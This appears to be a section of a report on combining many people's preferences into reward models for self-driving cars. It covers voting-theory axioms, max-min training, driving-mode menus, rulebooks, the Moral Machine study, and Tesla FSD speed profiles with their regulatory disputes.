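|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.27 |
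| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 7 | 9 | −0.27 |

The scores come from a linear reward trained on consistent answers about A, B and C. Everybody likes smoothness, but the best fit gives it a weight of zero and briskness a weight of 0.27, because briskness alone can reproduce the votes. The model therefore ranks D last, although everyone prefers D to C and D has both the highest average (7.8) and the best value for the worse-off group (7).

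Asking raters about D would fix this reward, but more comparisons don't always help. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires X to score above Y if everyone prefers X. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever some available reward function can do so. The paper proves that linear rewards trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of other convex losses, can violate both requirements even when every rater has compared every pair. Soft-TAC's loss isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

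Their proof starts with two groups that rank three options in opposite orders, then adds a near copy of each option. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the disputed comparisons between very different options determine the fit. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after it is corrected.

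A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They restored it for linear rewards, under further assumptions, by using comparisons that cover every direction in feature space evenly and whose two options always differ by the same amount. Even then, majority consistency could fail. A driving team can't arrange its data this evenly, but it can choose pairs that vary smoothness and briskness separately instead of using whatever its planner proposes.

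Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. Still, a team can easily check for this failure by listing the pairs on which all its raters agreed and counting how many the reward model gets wrong.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that meets both requirements. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. Their version fills the ranking from the top, skipping any option that would contradict a unanimous preference or leave a ranking that no linear reward can produce. In the example, it ranks the options A, B, D, C. D is now above C, but A still comes first and the smaller group still gets a ride it values at 0. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on majority labels also follows the Copeland rule when each option has its own score.

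Nasipuri and colleagues instead adjust each option's score away from the linear formula, by as little as possible. New options have no adjustments, so a car on the road could use only the linear part. On a dataset of people's judgements about deliberation, the linear part broke the two requirements 16% less often than a model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry.

### Training for the worst-off group

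A team can aim for the outcome that C represents. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst, which is known as the max-min approach. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's answers. They then retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, they repeatedly identify the group with the lowest reward and improve the policy for that group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

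The experiments used language models, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. The first experiment measured how well a single reward model, trained on the pooled preferences of two groups with different tastes, predicted each group's preferences.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
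| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the model did no better than chance for the minority. The clustering method sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. For this pair of groups, the max-min policy's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% of the time by the minority's. For a policy trained on the pooled 10-to-1 data, the rates were 55.1% and 45.1%.

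Max-min seems to have almost no downside in these results, but perhaps only because the groups' preferences were compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Riders choosing between A and C face a real conflict, since the larger group loses five points so that the smaller one can gain five. According to *MPO* (2025), max-min training is also unstable and takes a lot of computation, because it balances competing goals and needs several reward models.

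Max-min can also let a small group decide for everyone. Suppose 98% of riders value A at 10 and C at 5, while 2% value A at 4 and C at 5. Max-min picks C, which gives 98% of riders five points less than A would, and the other 2% one point more.

One reply is to count only groups above a minimum size. Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a distribution of values for each option and can then score the option by a low quantile, such as the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. In a test on chatbots, a reward model scored this way preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13% of the time, down from 32%, and was no worse at judging helpfulness. Scoring by the 10% quantile would ignore a complaint shared by 2% of riders but not one shared by 40%, so it would still pick C in the original example.

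Ignoring 2% of riders may be reasonable if they find a ride slightly dull, but not if it makes them sick. A team could instead set a minimum score, rule out any trajectory that falls below it for any group, and choose the remaining trajectory with the highest average. With a minimum of 3, this rule selects B in the original example. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but a stated number is easier to challenge than a preference hidden in pooled data.

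### Comparing one rider's points with another's

Averaging ratings assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which may be impossible to check. For example, two riders may both rate a drive 3 when one is mildly bored and the other is frightened.

The team may not need to know exactly how the two groups' points compare, because it can work out how far off its estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, B keeps the highest average as long as one point for the smaller group is worth between half a point and three points for the larger group. If the ratio could be as high as four, the team can't rule out C.

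Another problem with max-min is that it compares levels as well as differences. Adding six points to each of the smaller group's values, for example, makes them 6, 9 and 11. This changes nobody's choices and B still has the highest average, but max-min now picks B instead of C. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because the formula uses only differences. A team with a separate reward model for each group therefore has to set the zero itself, for instance by giving one ordinary drive the same score in every group. This assumes that the drive is equally good for every group.

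Teams can put everyone's preferences on a common scale by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. In the original example, B then averages 0.72, A 0.60 and C 0.40. But this gives a rider who barely notices the difference between A and C as much weight as one who dreads A.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) estimate a distribution of preference strengths instead of assuming that all preferences are equally strong. They point out that a single strength can let common but weak preferences outweigh rare but strong ones. On a dataset with diverse raters, their method fitted the preferences of demographic groups better on average, with little loss in overall performance. But it infers strength from how consistent the choices are, so it could overestimate how strongly a rider feels if they always pick the slightly smoother drive but hardly care about the difference.

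Asking raters better questions may help more. With one comparison per person, a team can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split between two firm camps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences. They also note that how long people take to answer indicates something about how strong their preferences are. A driving team could ask raters how many extra minutes they would travel to avoid trajectory A, although a minute matters more to some people than to others.

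### One reward fitted to two kinds of rider

Combining conflicting preferences can produce a compromise that nobody likes. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. A model trained on their pooled answers learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. The researchers call this annotator misspecification (rater misspecification in this report), meaning that the model wrongly assumes one person gave all the answers.

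The same effect appeared with sentences. One simulated rater preferred short sentences and the other long ones, and the trained model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the trained model produced both kinds, as it should. So the failure came from mixing two raters' answers, not from having two preferred lengths.

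Some conflicting driving preferences allow a compromise. Someone who likes a one-second following gap and someone who likes three seconds might both accept two. But if one rider wants to overtake a tractor and another wants to stay behind it, a car that pulls halfway out and hesitates would suit neither and would be dangerous.

Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave which answer, but the same approach failed on the sentences. If a team has rater identifiers, it can cluster raters by their answers, as in max-min training. Halpern and colleagues describe a method without clusters, which fits a small set of reward models so that the share of models that score X above Y matches the share of people who prefer X to Y.

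A reward model can match the overall shares and still be wrong about what each group prefers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose a given option. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would predict the overall 50% correctly but be wrong about both groups. If the team wants to know what each group prefers, its test of a clustered reward model should therefore report accuracy for each group, including for people who took no part in the clustering.

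### When to offer a menu

A team with several reward models can turn them into driving modes and let riders choose. In the original example, the larger group would pick A and the smaller group C. The average would then be 8, higher than with any single trajectory (B's is 6.6). The worse-off group would still get 5.

Each rider who chooses the wrong mode loses five points, so the menu beats B only if fewer than 28% choose wrongly. The error rate could easily be higher than that if people choose by name alone, since about half of the students in Basu and colleagues' study were wrong about which style was closest to their own. A short trial of each mode would probably help more than a better label. Even with a menu, the team still needs an aggregation rule for when two passengers with opposite tastes share a car, and for how much the preferences of people outside the car should count.

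The people who would use a driving mode should decide how it drives, within limits that engineers and regulators set. A team could ask people to judge unlabelled rides, group the people by their answers, train a reward for each group and name the modes last, rather than defining the styles in advance as in the Gran Turismo study. The team could then check whether new riders who choose a mode by its name still prefer it after trying the others.

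Age or country is a poor substitute for those judgements. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using such descriptors to define a group and check how well a model serves it, not to assume what its members want. An older driver may like brisk cornering, so the car shouldn't start them in a "senior" mode.

Clusters can also hide differences between their members. The smaller group's average values for B and C are 3 and 5. Suppose half of its members value B at 6 and C at 2, while the other half value them at 0 and 8. A menu of only A and C would then give one rider in five a value of 2, when B would have given them 6. Adding B as a third mode raises the overall average from 8 to 8.8.

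A team can look for such splits by testing a cluster's reward model on each member's held-out answers. But every extra mode leaves fewer raters to train each reward, so at some point it makes more sense to adapt the reward to each rider instead.

### Trying the rules on driving

The experiments on pooled rewards, max-min training and rater misspecification used text or artificial data, so they don't show how often the choice of rule would change what a car does. In driving research, Helou and colleagues derived their labels from a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes, so the labels roughly follow a Borda count among the drives in each scene. Models tested on these labels are therefore judged by roughly that rule. Vote counts alone can't identify the worst-off group because they don't show which raters shared the same tastes.

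In Haselberger and colleagues' simulator, the passive style had the highest average comfort and the smallest spread between people. Maximizing average comfort would favor that style, and protecting the least comfortable riders probably would too. These two rules are more likely to conflict over decisions such as overtaking, where a cautious choice delays some riders.

A team with several people's ratings of the same rides can check how often the choice of rule changes the result. For each scene, it can find which drive wins by majority vote, by average rating and by the worst-off group's rating, then count the scenes where the winners differ. If all three rules give the same winner in 95 scenes out of 100, the team only has to decide between the rules for the other five.

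## Other road users, the law and driving modes on sale

A rider who picks a brisk driving mode saves time, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear part of the risk. Rules for combining preferences don't protect these people if the team never collected their preferences. They are even less likely to be among the raters when a team trains a separate reward model for each driving style and recruits people who want that style.

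### What a brisk ride costs other people

A car takes 60 seconds to cross a 500-metre zone at the 30 km/h limit. At 44 km/h it takes about 41, which saves the rider 19 seconds. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a Belgian association's report on Tesla's driver-assistance system, cites the World Health Organization to show that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30. Riders who compare clips of the two drives will notice the difference in pace, but the clips won't show the extra danger unless someone steps into the road.

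One way to count other people is to put them in the reward. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, use a formula from social psychology:

total reward = own reward × cos φ + others' reward × sin φ

The angle φ sets how much weight other people's reward gets in the car's decisions. At 0° only the car's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only other people's counts. Suppose pushing into a queue raises the car's reward by 3 points and lowers the other drivers' by 4. At 20° the total is 3 × 0.94 − 4 × 0.34, or about 1.5, so the car pushes in. At 45° the total is about −0.7, so it waits. The car switches from pushing in to waiting at about 37°.

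In simulated motorway merging, Toghi and colleagues found that traffic was safer and flowed better when the automated cars were neither completely selfish nor completely selfless. But the designers decided what counted as a gain or loss for the other drivers, and the simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists.

At any angle below 90°, a large enough gain for the rider outweighs a given loss to everyone else. That may be acceptable when the loss is a few seconds of delay. It is much harder to defend when the loss is danger to a cyclist, because only the rider chose the mode and benefits from it. Many people would therefore rule out some trajectories on legal and safety grounds first, and use riders' preferences only to choose among the rest.

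### What the law leaves open

Following the law doesn't settle how a car should drive, because many different ways of driving are legal. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023) point out in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* that written traffic law leaves some situations ambiguous and that drivers resolve them with courtesy and unwritten rules. In their example, a driver who has priority slows down to let another car turn first. If the turning car waits for its legal turn, both cars stand still. If it goes, it may not be following the law as written, but it does what the other driver expects.

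Always giving way isn't an obvious solution either. Zhao and colleagues mention a worry that human drivers will learn to bully cars that always cooperate. A timid mode could then leave its riders, and the cars behind them, waiting at junctions.

Legal limits can protect people outside the car from the worst driving, but how the car drives within those limits still affects them. Two lawful ways of passing a cyclist may take the same time and feel identical to the car's passenger, yet one may frighten the cyclist. A team that asks only passengers would miss this difference. It could also show both passes from the cyclist's position and ask people who cycle to compare them.

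### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

A rulebook ranks limits like these. Helou and colleagues tested one with 14 rules on the Reasonable Crowd data. Its top rule is to avoid hitting vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. Each trajectory gets a violation score for each rule, which is 0 if the car kept the rule and rises with the severity of the breach.

The rulebook compares two trajectories by the most important rule that each one breaks. The trajectory whose rule is less important ranks higher. If that rule is the same for both, the trajectory with the smaller violation ranks higher. The rulebook does not rank the trajectories if neither breaks a rule, or if the two rules are unranked relative to each other.

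The invented example below compares this method with a weighted sum, the kind of reward the earlier examples used. The rules are listed from most to least important, and each weight is the penalty per point of violation.

| | Hits a pedestrian (weight 10) | Drives on the wrong side (weight 3) | Passes too close on the right (weight 1) | Total penalty | Rank by weighted sum | Rank by rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
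| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The weighted sum ranks hitting a pedestrian (C) as better than passing much too close to another vehicle (D), because enough of a minor fault can outweigh a major one. The rulebook prevents this by never letting a less important fault, however large, outweigh a more important one. For the same reason, it ranks A, which barely crosses the centre line, as worse than D.

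### Where the rulebook and the crowd disagree

Both problems appeared in the real data. The rulebook could rank 1,564 of the 1,682 pairs and matched the crowd's label on 78.9% of them. Most of the other 118 pairs were a choice between driving close to a vehicle on the left and driving close to one on the right, and the rulebook doesn't rank one above the other. The rulebook came close to the models trained on this data, which is a good result because experts wrote it without seeing the data.

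In one pair of drives, one hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle. Of the 34 raters, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that drive higher, because the other drive broke its top rule. But logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher.

The random forest's overall accuracy doesn't show this, because one pair in 1,682 changes it by 0.06 percentage points whether the mistake concerns a pedestrian's life or a car's position in its lane. Helou and colleagues say that training could give more weight to pairs with collisions, although such pairs are already common in the data. A team should also report accuracy separately for pairs in which someone outside the car gets hurt, and examine every error.

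The opposite problem appears in the pair where all 14 raters preferred a slight drift onto the wrong side of the road to a very close pass. The rulebook ranks keeping to the correct side above clearance on the right, so strict priority favours the drive that every rater rejected. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of the more important rule if they fall below a threshold learned from data. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.2 for driving on the wrong side would move A from third place to first and leave C last. The collision rules should have no such threshold.

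Somebody still has to rank the 14 rules. There are 91 pairs, and ranking each pair either way or leaving it unranked allows up to 3⁹¹ (about 10⁴³) rulebooks. Helou and colleagues expect preference data and traffic law to help narrow the choice. But their raters were all experienced drivers and their scenes contained no bicycles, so their data can't show how much room a cyclist wants or whether people who walk everywhere would rank the rules the same way.

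### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used a website to ask the general public about pedestrians. They showed visitors a car that could not avoid killing someone and asked which of two groups it should spare. They collected about 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

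The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. This difference in leniency matters for driving rules because it concerns whether people who break the law lose some of their claim to protection.

The respondents had chosen to visit the site, and those who gave personal details were mostly young, educated men. Collecting forty million answers can't correct for that bias.

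Later research supports some of the earlier findings and undermines others. In 2020, Awad and colleagues reported the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, although approval rates varied. These participants had also chosen to take part online. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published the same year, Bigman and Gray let people answer that a car should treat both sides equally, and most did so when the sides differed in age, sex or social status. Some of the original preferences therefore probably arose because the question forced people to favour one side.

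Critics also doubt that crash dilemmas have much to do with driving. De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that such dilemmas are rare, and that a car would struggle to recognise one or to act on a carefully chosen answer. Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), pointed to ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a limited view. These are more relevant to driving styles because a car's speed on the approach affects how often emergencies happen and how badly they end. Moral Machine participants did not have to say how much delay they would accept to make an emergency less likely.

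### Tesla's five profiles

Drivers can already buy named driving styles. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Its manual, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles.

| Profile | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Stays under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
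| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lane frequently |

The manual describes how each profile behaves, but not whose judgements Tesla used to set the differences between them.

A driving style that includes breaking the law can lead to a recall. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, Tesla's older Average and Assertive profiles could roll through stop signs, which is illegal. Tesla removed this behaviour through a recall in early 2022, after talks with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

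NHTSA's response to Mad Max was milder. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reports that in late 2025 the agency asked Tesla for more information and said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. That answer doesn't work for a robotaxi with nobody driving. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency is reviewing a petition about some 1,000 such cars, which doesn't mean it has found that they speed.

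Waymo's robotaxis have also become more assertive. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that the company had made the change to help its cars cope with busy streets in San Francisco. This can benefit people outside the car too, because a robotaxi that hesitates at every junction delays the drivers and everyone else behind it. Pedestrians at those junctions may still prefer a hesitant car.

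### Whether speeding can be a preference

In Europe, the argument has been about speed. In *Article 39*, its evidence for EU approval, Tesla asks for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when this suits the surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen moments in Europe when the system was over the detected limit. In 98% of what it calls high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it.

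Under this argument, other drivers' speeds in effect count as votes on how fast the car should go. That is partly reasonable on a motorway, where a car much slower than the rest can be a hazard. But the median leaves out people on foot. And if many cars adjust to surrounding traffic, they will increasingly be adjusting to each other.

Tesla also reports 40–69% fewer serious collisions per mile with the system than in its manually driven cars with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic. The fleet-wide studies break the results down by type of road, period and whether the system or a person was driving, but not by speed profile. They therefore can't show whether the Mad Max profile is more dangerous than Sloth, which matters most for deciding which styles to allow.

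European authorities disagreed about how much speeding to allow. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority's own tests included more than 1,000 runs. The system then let drivers choose how far above the limit the car would go. GoAuto (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless this setting was removed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the setting was already illegal. Germany's transport minister, however, supported fast approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026).

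In November, RDW approved Tesla's request for a much lower cap on speeding. The car may now exceed the limit by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 30 km/h zone, the maximum falls from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. EU member states may vote on approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Courteous and too fast

The Belgian tests, done before the new cap, show that a car can be considerate in some ways but not others. In the Brussels region, the system broke the speed limit on 55% of the stretches tested in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches. It went even faster where traffic flowed freely, so keeping up with other cars probably doesn't explain all of the speeding. It also tried several times to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. Yet johanna.be found that it generally treated pedestrians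 and cyclists carefully and often gave way to them.

Official Belgian tests had also found the driving mostly defensive and cautious, according to a letter reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD*. The two sets of tests don't necessarily conflict, because a car can yield to every cyclist and still drive too fast when none are around. A single scale from timid to aggressive can't describe such a car. A reward model that gave it a middling score would hide its speeding, which residents had most reason to complain about.

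The speeding also had a cause that no style setting can fix. In many of the zones, the car read the 30 km/h sign correctly and then displayed a limit of 50. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the display was wrong in 90% of the zones and that the car showed the right limit on none of the six cycle streets tested. A legal cap on preferences protects people only when the car has the right speed limit. If the new cap applies to the limit the car is using, a car that uses 50 in a 30 zone could still do 55.

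### What mode choices and complaints reveal

Until 2025, Tesla owners could set their own maximum speed. Tesla then removed this setting, and the driving profile now controls both speed and style. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that owners objected. Many want the profile to control style and the driver to control speed. In reward model terms, Tesla has tied the weights on speed and style together, so someone who wants to keep up with traffic but rarely change lanes may find no profile that fits.

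People can make the same complaint for different reasons. One owner told NHTSA (2025) that Standard felt unsafe because it often sped on motorways, overtook aggressively and gave no way to set a maximum speed. A writer at Electrek was happy for the car to exceed the limit, within reason, but wanted to choose the margin. Bringing back the old speed setting might satisfy both, but making Standard slower for everybody might annoy the writer. A team that only counted complaints about speed would miss this difference.

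Mode choices are hard to interpret for other reasons. IT之家 reports that profiles can change greatly from one software update to the next. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. Someone's choice of Standard in March may therefore be weak evidence that they would like Standard in June. Drivers also pay any speeding fines, so they may choose Sloth more to avoid fines than because they like slow driving. Sloth is also the default, and the car remembers the last profile used, so some people may never have chosen a profile.

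Complaints come only from people annoyed enough to write. They can reveal a fault that no rater noticed, but a company can't tell from them how common a preference is unless it also knows how many drivers are satisfied. It would learn more from a blind trial of the driving profiles with a random sample of owners.

Even that would cover only the people inside the car, and mostly the driver. Tesla now says it wants to train the system to suit its occupants' preferences, and owners report that they often take over because the speed is wrong. These takeovers are useful evidence of what drivers want, but a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb to let a fast car pass has no similar way to register an objection.

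The car's cameras may still have recorded the pedestrian stepping back. Zhao and colleagues estimate how cooperative drivers are from their trajectories alone. A company could similarly count how often each profile makes other drivers brake sharply or cyclists swerve, and compare the profiles on the same roads. The counts would include only visible reactions, so they would miss people who were frightened but didn't move, and those who had stopped using the street.
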